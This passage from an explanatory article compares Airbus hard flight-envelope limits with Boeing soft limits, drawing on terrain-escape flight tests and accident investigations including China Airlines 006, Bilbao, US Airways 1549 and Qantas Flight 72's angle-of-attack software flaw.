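Bartley also states the design principle, which is to inform pilots and leave the decision to them. Boeing's system therefore depends on the pilot understanding the warning. A pilot who understands why the column has become heavier can choose whether to keep pulling, but a frightened pilot may pull harder and stall the 777. An Airbus in normal law would prevent that stall.

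Another argument for soft limits is that sensors can fail. Rogers cites John Cashman, Boeing's director of flight tests, on cases in which lightning welded both of an aircraft's angle-of-attack vanes in place and caused false stall warnings. If a hard limit acted on such readings, the crew might be unable to slow down enough to land safely. With a soft limit, the same fault distracts the pilot and takes effort to overcome, but the pilot can still use the elevators.

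The choice may also have had an engineering reason. Rogers cites unpublished Boeing and Calspan research that found rising force suits a sidestick poorly. This is probably because a column moves far enough for a pilot to distinguish an ordinary pull from the extra resistance near a limit, while on a small sidestick, which a pilot moves mostly with the wrist, the two would be within a few degrees of each other. The finding is hard to assess because nobody outside the research can check the data. Even if it is right, it does not explain why a manufacturer would choose a sidestick, or why one that uses a column could not impose hard limits.

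### Why MCAS on the 737 MAX is not a soft limit

The 737 does not have the 777's system. SKYbrary lists the 777, 787 and 747-8 as Boeing's fly-by-wire types. On the 737, including the MAX, cables still run from the column to the hydraulic units that move the elevators. The MAX has electrically signalled spoilers, but these do not provide fly-by-wire pitch protection.

The MAX has the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which trims the stabilizer nose-down when it receives a high angle-of-attack reading. MCAS is not a hard limit, because it does not set a maximum angle of attack. It also differs from the 777's soft limits. On a 777, a pilot who pulls harder gets more nose-up response, and the resistance ends when the aircraft returns to the envelope. MCAS instead changes the aircraft's trim. On the MAX as Boeing first delivered it, pulling back did not stop the stabilizer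 from moving, so the elevators had to work against it.

On the 787, if a jammed or failed trim switch keeps trimming the nose down while the pilot pulls the column back, the computers stop responding to that switch.

### What other manufacturers chose

The aviation industry has accepted both hard and soft limits. A safety recommendation reproduced in SKYbrary's *SE040* calls for new aircraft to have low-speed protection, bank protection and automatic compensation for uneven thrust, using "hard or soft limits". The Aerospace Industries Association, a US trade body, took the request to Airbus, Boeing, Embraer and Bombardier. The 777 already had all three features. Above 80 knots, its computers apply rudder automatically when one engine produces at least about 10% of rated thrust more than the other. The recommendation was less demanding for turboprop makers because fly-by-wire protection did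 not exist for their aircraft.

Embraer's EMB-145 has a control column and a stick pusher that the crew can disconnect, while its Legacy 500 business jet has sidesticks and hard limits. Dassault's Falcon 7X and Gulfstream's G500, also business jets, have sidesticks and hard limits too. The G500's angle-of-attack limiter contributed to hard landings.

These pairings fit the Boeing and Calspan research, but the G500 complicates the explanation. Motors in its sidesticks can vary the force the pilot feels, so Gulfstream could signal a limit through a small control, but it chose a firm limit on angle of attack.

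## Do hard limits help or hinder a pilot in an emergency?

Hard limits can help a pilot in one emergency and get in the way in another, even when every sensor is working. A pilot who has to clear a ridge can pull the stick fully back without fear of a stall. But a pilot in a steep dive may need more g than the limit allows, and the limits may stop a pilot who is about to land from raising the nose when it has to rise.

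### Testing the escape from terrain

In the late 1990s, US airlines taught Airbus pilots to escape from terrain much as they would in a conventional aircraft. An industry task force had recommended raising the nose at 3 degrees a second, because studies found that 4 degrees a second performed little better. Airbus recommended pulling the stick fully back. According to Rogers, no US operator followed that advice, because none thought it prudent.

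His committee compared the techniques in flight, on a 777-300 in Seattle and an A330-200 in Toulouse. Four pilots evaluated the 777, and three of them then evaluated the A330. None had a rating on either type, though the three who flew the A330 had plenty of experience on the A320. Each run began in a descent of 1,500 feet a minute. The pilot then pulled up either smoothly, aiming for about 3 degrees a second, or hard, which meant full back stick on the A330 and an aggressive pull guided by the pitch limit indicator on the 777.

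The last column of the table shows how far above the starting height the hard pull had taken the aircraft when the smooth pull had just brought it back to that height.

| Aircraft and configuration | Pitch rate | Load factor | Height lost | Time below starting height | Lead of the hard pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A330, landing, 146 knots | 3.2°/s | 1.38 g | 82 ft | 7.8 s | |
| A330, landing, 145 knots, full back stick | 6.0°/s | 1.44 g | 52 ft | 5.3 s | 115 ft |
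| A330, flaps and gear up, 250 knots | 3.2°/s | 1.76 g | 68 ft | 5.7 s | |
| A330, flaps and gear up, 250 knots, full back stick | 5.5°/s | 1.83 g | 40 ft | 3.4 s | 172 ft |
| 777, landing, 150 knots | 4.0°/s | 1.6 g | 50 ft | 5.7 s | |
| 777, landing, 150 knots, hard pull | 7.6°/s | 1.7 g | 67 ft | 4.8 s | 50 ft |
| 777, flaps and gear up, 300 knots | 3.5°/s | 1.8 g | 80 ft | 4.7 s | |
| 777, flaps and gear up, 300 knots, hard pull | 6.0°/s | 2.25 g | 60 ft | 3.1 s | 140 ft |

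Rogers gives conflicting figures for the A330 in the landing configuration. His data table has the 82 and 52 feet shown here, while his text and chart have 75 and 35. Full back stick saved 30 feet by the table's figures and 40 feet by the others.

Full back stick hardly increased the load factor, so the saving must have come from somewhere else. A simple estimate of the height an aircraft loses while it stops a descent is

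$$h \approx w\,t + \frac{w^2}{2g\,(n-1)}$$

where $w$ is the rate of descent, here 25 feet a second, and $t$ is the delay before the load factor $n$ builds up. The second term comes to about 25 feet at 1.38 g and 22 feet at 1.44 g. That accounts for only 3 feet of the saving. The rest suggests that the full pull took effect about a second sooner. A pilot who is not worried about a stall or an overstress can pull at once, and with 25 feet going by every second, that matters more than a slightly higher load factor.

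In the landing configuration, the 777 lost more height with the hard pull than with the smooth one, which the simulator had not predicted. Rogers does not explain the result. It may be that the tail has to push down to raise the nose, which briefly reduces the aircraft's total lift, and a harder pull reduces it more. But each line of the table is a single run, so a small difference in timing could also account for the 17 feet.

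Pulling hard can also leave an aircraft too slow to keep climbing. In the same run, the pilot took the 777 to 30 degrees nose-up and set off the stick shaker. The aircraft gained 900 feet, but by then it had slowed to 105 knots and stopped climbing, even at full thrust. Hard limits do not prevent a pilot from trading speed for height, since the A330 also reached 26 to 31 degrees nose-up with full back stick. The table covers only the first seconds of an escape, and clearing a high mountain also depends on how well the aircraft can keep climbing.

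### What the committee concluded

The tests compared two techniques on each aircraft. They did not establish which aircraft escapes better, because the two flew at different weights and, with the flaps up, at different speeds. Rogers's committee found no distinct advantage for either design when pilots made a set input. When pilots aimed for a target and corrected as they went, they reached it faster and more consistently in the A330.

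Consistency matters because few pilots practise this manoeuvre in a real aircraft. The evaluators, who included a former US Air Force test pilot and a former test pilot instructor, found it hard to hold a pitch rate of 3 degrees a second. Neither aircraft displays pitch rate, and the evaluators tended to underestimate it at 250 to 300 knots. In the A330 simulator, trying to hold an exact pitch attitude added to their workload and led to overshoots. When they held the stick fully back, they could pay attention to the terrain instead.

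The committee recommended that Airbus operators adopt full back stick, and United Airlines changed its procedure as a result. Yet the committee preferred the 777's soft limits, a preference it called "a subjective judgement", because a pilot might one day face a situation the designers had not foreseen. It also wanted Boeing to borrow from Airbus by having the 777's computers respond to a hard pull with the greatest pitch rate possible within the angle-of-attack and load factor limits. The pilot would still be able to pull through those limits if that was not enough.

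Firm limits might have helped the crew of American Airlines Flight 965, a Boeing 757 that hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, in 1995 while they were trying to climb away. According to the accident report, which Rogers quotes, the aircraft could have been 300 feet above the point of impact if the pilot had held it perfectly at the angle of attack that triggers the stick shaker. Few pilots could do that by hand, but an Airbus in normal law holds its largest permitted angle of attack for as long as the pilot holds the stick back.

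The test runs support a limit that the pilot can pull against without hesitation. However, none of them reached 2.5 g, so they cannot show what a pilot loses by being unable to exceed the limit.

### How much height extra g would save

The argument for letting a pilot exceed 2.5 g is that hitting the ground does more damage than bending the aircraft. Its force depends on how steeply the aircraft is descending. If the speed and load factor stay constant, an aircraft pulling out of a dive at angle $\gamma$ loses

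$$h = \frac{V^2}{g}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{n-\cos\gamma}{n-1}\right)$$

before it is level. At 350 knots, the formula gives these figures:

| Dive angle | Height lost at 2.5 g | At 3.8 g | At 4.9 g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 degrees | 110 ft | 60 ft | 40 ft |
| 30 degrees | 930 ft | 510 ft | 370 ft |
| 60 degrees | 3,100 ft | 1,800 ft | 1,300 ft |

In the 10-degree dive, pulling 3.8 g instead of 2.5 g saves about 50 feet of altitude, as much as pulling half a second earlier. In a steep dive, it can save more than 1,000 feet. In a simulated Boeing 727 upset that Rogers describes, the pilot pulled 3.5 to 4 g, lost more than 5,000 feet, and recovered less than 5,000 feet above the ground. A 2.5 g limit would have left the pilot much less height above the ground.

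Extra g can also help after the descent has stopped. Another 1 g held for three seconds lifts an aircraft about 145 feet higher, and according to Evans, only about 100 feet separates survival from death in most collisions with terrain. But the wing can't always produce that g. Below 253 knots in the earlier A320 example, the aircraft reaches its angle-of-attack limit first, so raising the load factor limit would change nothing. A crew that gets a terrain warning on approach is therefore unlikely to benefit from a higher load factor limit.

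The 3.8 g column shows the load that the rules require an airliner to withstand without failing. Rogers suggests that a lightly loaded aircraft might survive more. An A320 that can carry 3.75 g at a take-off weight of 169,750 pounds supports a total load of about 636,600 pounds. Late in a flight, at 130,000 pounds, the same total load would be 4.9 g. Rogers concedes that no engineering analysis supports this number, citing a conversation with Airbus's head of engineering. Fuel in the wings also reduces bending, so an aircraft that has burned off its fuel may not be able to take proportionately more g. A pilot who exceeded 3.8 g would be risking structural failure, but that could still be the better choice if the alternative was certain impact.

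### China Airlines Flight 006

People who argue that pilots should be able to exceed the limits usually cite a Boeing 747SP that fell more than 30,000 feet over the Pacific on 19 February 1985. According to the NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), the aircraft was cruising at 41,000 feet with 274 people on board when its outer right engine lost thrust. The autopilot held height and used the ailerons and spoilers to stop the aircraft from rolling towards that engine, but it could not use the rudder, and the captain did not apply any. As the speed fell, the autopilot turned the control wheel further until it reached the autopilot's limit of about 23 degrees.

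The aircraft then began to roll right. By the time the captain disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose faster, it was already out of control. It entered cloud, made a full roll and pitched almost 70 degrees nose-down. The pilots thought their attitude displays had failed, but the NTSB concluded that the displays were working and the pilots had become disoriented. The flight recorder registered 4.8 g at about 30,500 feet and 5.1 g at about 19,000 feet. The captain regained control only after the aircraft came out of cloud at about 11,000 feet and he could see the horizon. He levelled off at about 9,500 feet and landed in San Francisco.

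The loads tore off large parts of both sides of the horizontal tail, including the whole left outboard elevator and most of the right one. They also bent the wings permanently upward by 2 to 3 inches, which was within Boeing's tolerance. Everyone survived, but two people were seriously injured.

Evans calls the outcome a triumph of rugged Boeing design, and Rogers lists it among events in which a crew "needed or used" more than 2.5 g to recover. The crew certainly used 5 g, which shows that an airliner can survive a pull well past its limit, but not that this crew needed one. The recorder shows that the second hard pull slowed the descent but did not end the emergency. Shortly afterwards, the recorded speed fell to between 54 and 110 knots, below the stalling speed of about 155, and the aircraft kept descending until the captain could see which way was up. By the pull-out formula, a pilot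 who knew the aircraft's attitude could have recovered at 2.5 g from a 60-degree dive at 500 knots in about 6,400 feet, and the 5.1 g pull came at 19,000 feet.

John Lauber, then head of Airbus's safety office in Washington, told Evans that an Airbus would not have got that far. On a four-engine A340, he argued, the low-speed protections would have made the autopilot give up height to keep its speed, well before the aircraft rolled over. In his view, the aim is to prevent the situations in which a pilot needs more than 2.5 g. The argument fits Flight 006, which lost speed for several minutes before it rolled. It works less well for upsets with an outside cause, such as severe wake turbulence, which can throw an airliner far out of its envelope in moments. An Airbus then switches to its abnormal attitude law, which still limits the load factor.

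### A button for another half g

Rogers proposed a sidestick button that would raise the limit from 2.5 g to 3 g with one press and to 3.5 g with a second. He also recommended research on a load factor limit that varies with the aircraft's weight, speed and balance, which would let an aircraft at low weight pull more g without the pilot having to raise the limit.

The F-16 fighter and the Airbus A300 both had limits that designers set without foreseeing what the aircraft would do. The F-16's hard limits did not give pilots enough control to recover from a deep stall that its designers had not predicted. Pilots who met it in flight could only eject, until a manual override gave them another option. The A300 is not fly-by-wire, but its cockpit displays reset themselves if the roll rate seemed impossibly high. One crew exceeded that rate during an upset and temporarily lost its displays.

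Lauber objected that an extra half g could take a pilot "from an incipient stall right into a stall". That could happen only if the button also raised the angle-of-attack limit. Above the speed at which the wing can produce 2.5 g, if the button changed only the load factor limit, the computers would still hold the aircraft at or below alpha max. His other objection is harder to answer. Few airline pilots have felt anything near 2.5 g, and nobody had the data to write a procedure for the button or train crews to use it. A pilot would have a few seconds to recognise that 2.5 g was not enough, and pressing the button too readily could damage an aircraft that would not have hit anything.

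### The landing at Bilbao

A limit can also act too early, which leaves a crew no time to respond when the aircraft is close to the ground. On the night of 7 February 2001, an Iberia A320 with 143 people on board was approaching Bilbao in gusty wind. A pilot with 423 flight hours was flying under the captain's supervision. Seconds before touchdown, both pilots pulled back to raise the nose, but the limit kept it from rising. The aircraft hit the runway at 1,200 feet a minute with its nose slightly down, and the recorder registered 4.75 g. The nose gear collapsed and the aircraft was damaged beyond economic repair. One passenger was seriously injured, probably in the evacuation.

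Spain's accident investigator explains the failure in CIAIAC's *Accident of aircraft Airbus A-320-214, registration EC-HKJ, at Bilbao Airport* (2006). The flight control software, a version called L80, did not wait for the angle of attack to reach alpha prot. It estimated where the angle was heading:

$$\alpha_{\text{anticipated}} = \alpha + f\,\frac{d\alpha}{dt}$$

The factor $f$ depended on how far the pilot pulled back the stick. It was zero below 5 degrees and rose to 1 at 10 degrees. Protection started when the anticipated angle of attack passed alpha prot, which was 12 degrees with full flaps. Airbus had added this term so that protection would start sooner if a pilot pulled up violently.

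At Bilbao, the aircraft flew through a downdraft and then a strong updraft below 100 feet, which made the angle of attack rise at about 3 or 4 degrees a second. The A320 adds the two pilots' stick inputs together, and with both pulling, the total soon passed 10 degrees. The angle of attack never exceeded 10 degrees, but adding 3 or 4 degrees to an angle near 10 takes the anticipated angle past 12. The computers therefore activated stall protection when the aircraft was 5 degrees below alpha max. The sensors were right, but the activation was false because the prediction was wrong.

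Two other features made matters worse. To end the protection, a pilot had to push the stick forward, which no pilot would do just above a runway with the aircraft sinking. The software also damps a slow oscillation called a phugoid, in which an aircraft trades speed for height and back. When an aircraft in this protection slows down, the damping lowers the nose. The wind then changed again and cut the airspeed by several knots, which the computers may have treated as the start of an oscillation. Although the pilots were pulling back, the left elevator moved no more than 3 degrees.

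Airbus put the recorded stick movements and the calculated winds into a simulation, and the simulated aircraft behaved as the real one had. Software versions before L80 had no anticipation term, and Airbus could not reproduce the accident with them. CIAIAC concluded that the accident happened because the angle-of-attack protection activated under a combination of gusts, windshear and simultaneous stick inputs that the design had not considered. Using less flap might have avoided the accident, because alpha prot would then have been 14.5 degrees. An earlier go-around might also have worked, but the captain selected go-around thrust below 50 feet, and the idling engines could not accelerate in time.

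Within weeks of the accident, Airbus told crews expecting gusts to land with less flap and at least 10 knots above the lowest speed they could normally select, and to go around at once if the "sink rate" warning sounded below 200 feet. It then released new software, L81, which removed the anticipation term on the A320. Below 200 feet, L81 also ended the protection when the pilot held the stick less than 8 degrees back and the angle of attack was at least 2 degrees below alpha prot, so the pilot no longer had to push the stick forward to leave it. The change became mandatory by December 2002. Flight International, an aviation magazine, reported that this was the second time Airbus had modified the alpha protection law on the A320 and A319.

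CIAIAC cites a similar landing before the one at Bilbao. In September 1999, an A320 touched down short of the usable runway at St. John's, Canada, after the protection prevented a gentle flare in turbulence. Canadian investigators also blamed optical illusions and the crew's late recognition of the danger.

A soft limit acting on the same prediction would have made the controls heavier, but the pilots could still have raised the nose. An override button would have helped much less, because the pilots had about five seconds between the downdraft and touchdown to realise that the protection was the problem and press the button.

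### Limits in the flare

The angle-of-attack protection also limited the captain of US Airways Flight 1549, this time when the aircraft really was close to the edge of its envelope. Geese had disabled both engines of the A320 after take-off from New York on 15 January 2009, and Chesley Sullenberger glided it onto the Hudson River. The auxiliary power unit, a small generator in the tail, kept the aircraft in normal law. All 155 people on board survived.

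The NTSB found in its 2010 report on the accident that the aircraft was slow enough in the last 150 feet to activate the protection. Sullenberger pulled the stick to its stop in the last 50 feet to soften the touchdown, but features of the control law weakened his input, and the aircraft did not reach the largest angle of attack that normal law permits. The phugoid damping that CIAIAC had described at Bilbao weakens inputs in this way. Damping is useful if the aircraft will keep flying for another minute, but just before a ditching the aircraft has no time to oscillate, and the pilot wants to use the remaining speed for lift.

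The aircraft hit the water while descending at about 750 feet a minute, more than three times the rate its makers had assumed when they certified it for ditching, and the impact tore open the underside of the rear fuselage. The protection's damping of Sullenberger's stick inputs was only part of the reason. The NTSB also found that his difficulty in holding his intended speed led to a high angle of attack, and so to the poor flare. It credited the protection with letting him pull fully back without risking a stall. Nobody knows how he would have fared without it. He might have flown a few knots faster, or stalled 50 feet above the river. The NTSB recommended that Airbus operators teach their pilots that the protection can weaken their stick inputs, but it did not ask for a new control law.

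Gulfstream's G500 and G600 had a similar problem in ordinary landings. In 2022, the FAA issued an airworthiness directive, a legally binding safety order, after the angle-of-attack limiter engaged during the flare in two landings in unstable air. Both aircraft came down quickly and were damaged. The directive restricted the winds in which crews could land while Gulfstream worked on its software.

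These landings leave the pilot much less height than a terrain escape does. In an escape, the limit holds the wing near its best performance for as long as the pilot keeps pulling, and the aircraft climbs away. In a flare, the pilot needs only a brief increase in lift, so a few feet above the runway it hardly matters that the aircraft could not sustain it. A limit set for continued flight can therefore be too cautious in a flare, but removing it near the ground would also be risky, because a stall at 50 feet leaves no room to recover. After Bilbao, Airbus kept the limit but made it easier for the pilot to leave the protection once the danger had passed.

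### What the accident record can settle

Individual cases cannot show how often hard limits help, because there is no accident report when they prevent a stall. Airbus reports a fall in loss-of-control accidents, but this does not isolate the effect of hard limits, because the newest generation of aircraft includes some with hard limits and some with soft ones.

Separating the two groups would not settle the question either. Fatal loss-of-control accidents have become so rare among these aircraft that a single one could reverse the ranking. The 777 and 787 are also long-haul aircraft, while the A320 family flies mostly short routes and so takes off and lands far more often per flight hour. Boeing's control column gives pilots cues that a sidestick does not, and these, rather than the limits, might explain any difference in the accident record.

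The figures also leave out some of the harm from hard limits. The Bilbao accident destroyed an A320, but it would normally count as a hard landing, not a loss of control in flight, and Flight 1549 would count as an engine failure. Loss-of-control statistics can therefore reflect the stalls that hard limits prevent but not the landings they make worse. That harm looks small beside the benefit, since nobody died at Bilbao or on the Hudson, and engineers could correct the Bilbao fault in software. A fair comparison of the designs would need an independent count of every event in which a limit acted, including the many that ended safely, and airlines hold most of that data.

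## Why did Qantas Flight 72 pitch down twice?

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth as Qantas Flight 72 pitched nose-down twice in smooth air, though neither pilot had pushed the stick forward. Its stall protection had acted on a false angle of attack. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and 9 of the 12 crew were injured. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), traces the accident to one faulty air data inertial reference unit and to a gap in the software that should have filtered out the unit's errors.

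### Two minutes of contradictory warnings

The aircraft was cruising at 37,000 feet on autopilot. The first officer had just left for a rest break, and the second officer had taken the seat beside the captain. At 12:40:26 local time, ADIRU 1, one of the aircraft's three, began to send false values, or spikes, mixed in with correct ones. Two seconds later the autopilot disconnected.

The crew then got contradictory warnings. In the next two minutes, the cockpit voice recorder picked up at least ten stall warnings, at least seven overspeed warnings and at least 22 caution chimes. The stall and overspeed warnings stopped almost as soon as they started. Speed and altitude fluctuated on the captain's display, but the first officer's display and the standby instruments stayed steady, so the captain flew by those. He engaged the second autopilot, which relies mainly on ADIRU 2, then disconnected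 it after 15 seconds because the unreliable airspeed procedure required him to.

Nothing in the cockpit pointed to a problem with the flight controls. The central warning display, which lists faults and the action each one requires, reported a fault only in the inertial half of the ADIRU. The angle of attack comes from the air data half.

At 12:42:27, while the second officer was asking the cabin crew over the interphone to send the first officer back to the flight deck, the elevators moved 10 degrees nose-down. The nose dropped to 8.4 degrees below the horizon, and the recorder registered −0.8 g near the aircraft's centre of gravity. The load at the back of the cabin probably went beyond −1.2 g. Even at −0.8 g, a person without a seat belt accelerates towards the ceiling at four-fifths of normal gravity and covers a metre in about half a second.

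Almost everyone who was not strapped in hit the ceiling. At least 60 passengers were sitting with their belts unfastened, and at least 23 were out of their seats. Twelve people were seriously injured, and another 39 received hospital treatment. The captain pulled back about a second after the pitch-down began, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. The aircraft lost 690 feet before he could climb back.

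At 12:45:08, while the crew was working through the fault messages, the aircraft pitched down again. The nose went to 3.5 degrees below the horizon and the aircraft lost 400 feet. The captain pulled back on the sidestick, which again had no effect at first.

### How the computers chose an angle of attack

The A330 has three primary flight control computers, and each receives the angle of attack from all three ADIRUs. For most quantities, the computers used the median of the three values, so one wild value could not affect the result. Airbus did not use the median for angle of attack because sensors 2 and 3 are close together on the right of the fuselage, while sensor 1 is on the left. If the aircraft flew slightly sideways, the two on the right could both be wrong by a similar amount, and the median would be wrong even though sensor 1 was correct.

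The computers therefore averaged sensors 1 and 2, one from each side, and used sensor 3 to check them. An average lets half of any error through, so the software needed further rules:

- **Rejection.** If one value differed from the median by more than a set threshold for more than one second, the computer ignored that ADIRU's air data for the rest of the flight.
- **Freezing.** If value 1 or value 2 differed from the median by more than the threshold, the computer kept using the last good angle for 1.2 seconds.
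- **Rate limiting.** In normal operation, the computer capped how fast the averaged angle could change.
- **Restart.** When the 1.2 seconds ended, the computer took the current average for one sample, without rate limiting and without comparing the values with the median. It then went back to normal operation.

Airbus included the restart rule because it considered 1.2 seconds the longest that the aircraft could use an old angle during a manoeuvre. The computers therefore had to take a fresh one at that point. The fresh value seemed safe because, under the rejection rule, a sensor that had been wrong throughout the freeze would already have been rejected after one second. This works if a fault persists or goes away for good, but it fails if the value goes wrong, recovers, and is wrong again when the freeze ends.

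On Flight 72, the true angle of attack was about 2.3 degrees, but ADIRU 1 produced false values of 50.6 degrees. The table shows the sequence that best explains the first pitch-down.

| Time from first spike | ADIRU 1 | ADIRU 2 | What the computer did | Angle used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2.3° | 2.3° | Averaged the two | 2.3° |
| 0 s | 50.6° | 2.3° | Froze the last good angle and began the one-second count | 2.3° |
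| Less than 1 s | 2.3° | 2.3° | Ended the count, kept the frozen angle | 2.3° |
| 1.2 s | 50.6° | 2.3° | Took a fresh average without checking it | 26° |
| 1.2 to 1.6 s | 50.6° | 2.3° | Kept averaging | 26° |
| After 1.6 s | 2.3° | 2.3° | Brought the angle down at the limited rate | Falling from 26° |

The false angle is simply $(50.6 + 2.3)/2 \approx 26$ degrees. Neither spike lasted a full second, so the computers never rejected ADIRU 1.

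This sequence is a reconstruction. The flight data recorder stored the angle of attack once a second, while the ADIRU sent it 16 times a second, so the recording could not show how long each spike lasted. Airbus first put the recorded elevator movements into a simulation and found that they explained the aircraft's motion without any turbulence. It then showed that the pilots' stick movements could not explain the elevator movements. Finally, it simulated two spikes and varied how long the second one outlasted the freeze. The simulation reproduced the recorded elevator movement when the second spike outlasted the freeze by about 0.4 seconds. The recorder also stored an angle of attack of 50.6 degrees just before each pitch-down, which supports the reconstruction.

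The faulty ADIRU produced many chances for two spikes to occur 1.2 seconds apart. In the first 12 minutes of spikes, 29 of the recorder's samples, about 4%, showed 50.6 degrees. By a rough estimate that assumes the spikes came at random, each freeze had a 1 in 25 chance of ending during another spike. But the ADIRU could also malfunction for a long time without harm. On a flight in September 2006, the same unit in the same aircraft set off false stall warnings for 30 minutes, and the crew reported no effect on the flight path.

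### Where ten degrees of elevator came from

Two functions responded to the false 26-degree angle of attack. Stall protection could move the elevators about 4 degrees nose-down in those conditions, and anti-pitch-up compensation could add 6 degrees. At high speed and high angle of attack, the tips of a swept wing can stall first, which moves the centre of lift forward and tends to raise the nose. The compensation counters this by pushing the nose down. It works only above Mach 0.65 with the flaps and landing gear up, which is how the aircraft was flying.

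The software added the two orders together, which made 10 degrees. The recorder showed a maximum of 10.3.

A larger spike would have done less harm, because the computers drop to alternate law and end stall protection if the angle they use goes above 30 degrees. With a true angle of 2.3 degrees, a spike of more than about 58 degrees would have pushed the average past 30 and left only the 6 degrees of compensation. The actual 50.6-degree spike raised the average enough to trigger both functions but not enough to turn either off.

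For about 1.8 seconds, the captain's stick had no effect on pitch, because even full back stick orders only alpha max and the false angle was well beyond that. Rate limiting, which was meant to keep sudden jumps out of the calculation, had failed to exclude this jump at the restart and then prolonged the lockout by slowing the return to the correct value. The second spike lasted only 0.4 seconds longer than the freeze, but the angle took about another 1.4 seconds to fall below the point at which the two functions stopped.

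With a soft limit, the captain's pull could have reached the elevators at once. That would have shortened the pitch-down, but the captain could not have pulled early enough to prevent it, and it might not have spared many passengers from injury. The recorder, whose times are precise only to the second, shows that the elevators reached their full 10 degrees in the same second as the captain's first pull, and that the strongest negative load came one second later.

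### Why the second pitch-down was milder

Each primary computer has two channels. One commands the elevators, while the other repeats the calculation and compares the results. Their clocks are not synchronised, so they read the ADIRUs at slightly different moments, which makes it easier to catch some errors. When the false angle of attack jumped to 26 degrees, and again as it fell, the two channels held different values. In computer 1, the monitoring channel found the elevators out of position and removed the computer from elevator control.

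Computer 2 took over the elevators. Computer 3, which briefly became the master that calculates orders for the others, also detected a mismatch between its channels and shut down. The crew reset it two minutes later, following the instructions on the warning display.

Changing computers did not help, because all three used the same algorithm and received the same data from ADIRU 1. Computer 2 commanded the second pitch-down. This time, one pair of spikes does not reproduce the recorded elevator movement. The simulation that matched it required at least four successive spikes and two freezes, and in that simulation the captain's stick did not affect pitch for about 2.8 seconds.

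The second event was milder because the aircraft lost normal law partway through. Computer 2 detected a mismatch and stopped controlling the elevators, and computer 3 shut down again. Computer 1 became master again, but it could no longer run normal law after its earlier fault, so the aircraft went into alternate law. Stall protection stopped, and only the 6 degrees of compensation remained. The recorder showed the elevators at 5.4 degrees nose-down and a lowest load of +0.2 g, at which people feel very light but are not thrown at the ceiling.

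The computers had still not rejected the data from ADIRU 1, which kept sending spikes until the aircraft landed. The compensation also works in alternate law, so a third, milder pitch-down was still possible while the aircraft was above Mach 0.65 with its flaps and gear up.

### What the crew could do

In the two minutes before the first pitch-down, the crew could have prevented it only by switching off the air data half of ADIRU 1. The switch was on the overhead panel, but the crew received no message to use it, and its fault light was off. The message for an air data fault appeared only 33 minutes after the spikes began. The ATSB concluded that nobody could reasonably have expected this crew, or most others, to work this out in time. The crew of the 2006 flight switched off the air data, but only after half an hour and after noticing an intermittent fault light.

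Between the two pitch-downs, the pilots followed the instructions on the warning display. They changed the source of the captain's attitude and heading information and reset computer 3. Neither action stopped the false angle-of-attack data from reaching the flight control computers.

After the second pitch-down, new messages kept appearing at the top of the display faster than the crew could deal with them, and the pilots could not silence the false warnings. Automatic trim had stopped because all three primary computers had recorded faults. The captain trimmed by hand, and the crew thought the aircraft was in direct law when it was in alternate law. The mistake was easy to make because alternate law normally keeps automatic trim.

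The crew decided to land at Learmonth, the nearest suitable airport, and declared an emergency once they heard how serious the injuries were. They called Qantas's maintenance staff in Sydney by satellite phone. The staff could see the aircraft's fault messages and noticed that they had ADIRU 1 in common, but suggested only switching off computer 3, which did not stop the warnings. The captain flew by hand on the standby instruments and descended in wide turns in case the nose dropped again. He landed at 13:32, 50 minutes after the first pitch-down.

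The captain's restraint also mattered, because a harsher recovery would have thrown people around the cabin again. A pilot whose stick has no effect may pull harder, and the aircraft will follow that larger input as soon as control returns. The captain pulled moderately, and the highest load in either recovery was 1.56 g.

### What is known about the faulty ADIRU

The false values arose in the unit's central processor module, where the software packs each value into a 32-bit word with a label that identifies it. The module intermittently paired values with the wrong labels, so the unit could send out another quantity's value as an angle of attack. The fault affected every quantity that the unit supplied.

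The two halves of the unit shared this module, but the fault affected them differently. The air data half calculates nearly every value from a new measurement, so its output was correct again as soon as a spike ended. The inertial half builds each value on earlier ones, so its errors persisted. The unit detected the inertial errors and marked that data as invalid, but it sent most of the air data spikes as valid. Its self-tests checked whether values were in a plausible range, but they ran before the packing stage. Even after that stage, they would have accepted the 50.6 degrees, because the permitted range was −40 to +90 degrees.

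Investigators never found out what triggered the fault. They knew of three cases, all on Qantas A330s off Western Australia. The same ADIRU failed in September 2006 and October 2008, and a second unit failed in December 2008. Because of the location, people suspected a naval radio station near Learmonth. The ATSB's interim report, *In-flight upset* (2009), describes a test flight of nearly 11 hours in the Flight 72 aircraft, with interference sensors beside the ADIRU wiring. The aircraft spent about two hours near the station while the station was transmitting, and the sensors measured nothing unusual.

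Engineers also took the failed unit apart and tested its nine modules separately, subjected the whole unit to vibration and rapid temperature changes, and examined components under high magnification. They exposed another unit of the same model to interference at about 2.5 times the power its specification required. None of these tests reproduced the fault. The investigation also judged that software errors, overheating and interference from other onboard equipment were unlikely causes.

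One remaining possible cause was a high-energy particle from the atmosphere striking a chip and changing its data. The two units had no circuits to detect and correct such errors. The manufacturer, Northrop Grumman, added those circuits to units built after 2002. But the ATSB could not test the two units at a suitable facility and had too little evidence to say whether a particle was involved.

Particles alone would not explain why one unit failed twice. More than 8,000 units of this model were in service, and if all had been equally likely to fail, the chance of two of the three failures occurring in the same unit would have been about 1 in 2,700. The two affected units also had processor components from the same or adjacent manufacturing batches. The investigation therefore concluded that a rare event had probably triggered the fault in hardware that was slightly more vulnerable than usual,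 and that few other units shared the weakness.

### Why design review and testing missed the case

Airbus introduced the flaw while fixing a different one. The A330 and A340 were originally going to use the A320's angle-of-attack algorithm, which had no 1.2-second freeze. On an A340 test flight in December 1991, sensors 2 and 3 were temporarily wrong, and the computers rejected the correct value from sensor 1. Airbus then redesigned the algorithm, adding the freeze and its restart rule.

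Airbus's safety assessment had listed a false activation of the angle-of-attack protection, with a pitch-down that the crew could not counteract, and classified the effect as hazardous, one step below catastrophic. The only cause it identified was two ADIRUs sending wrong angle-of-attack values at the same time. Airbus calculated that the probability of this was below one in a billion per flight hour and assumed that no fault in a single ADIRU could cause the same effect.

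The assessment relied heavily on what engineers already knew about how the equipment could fail. Northrop Grumman's analysis of the ADIRU did not include repeated spikes. Airbus knew that angle-of-attack spikes occurred, but had seen very few, if any, on a single flight. The new algorithm was formally required to behave acceptably if one of the three values ran away. It could handle a steadily wrong value and a single spike.

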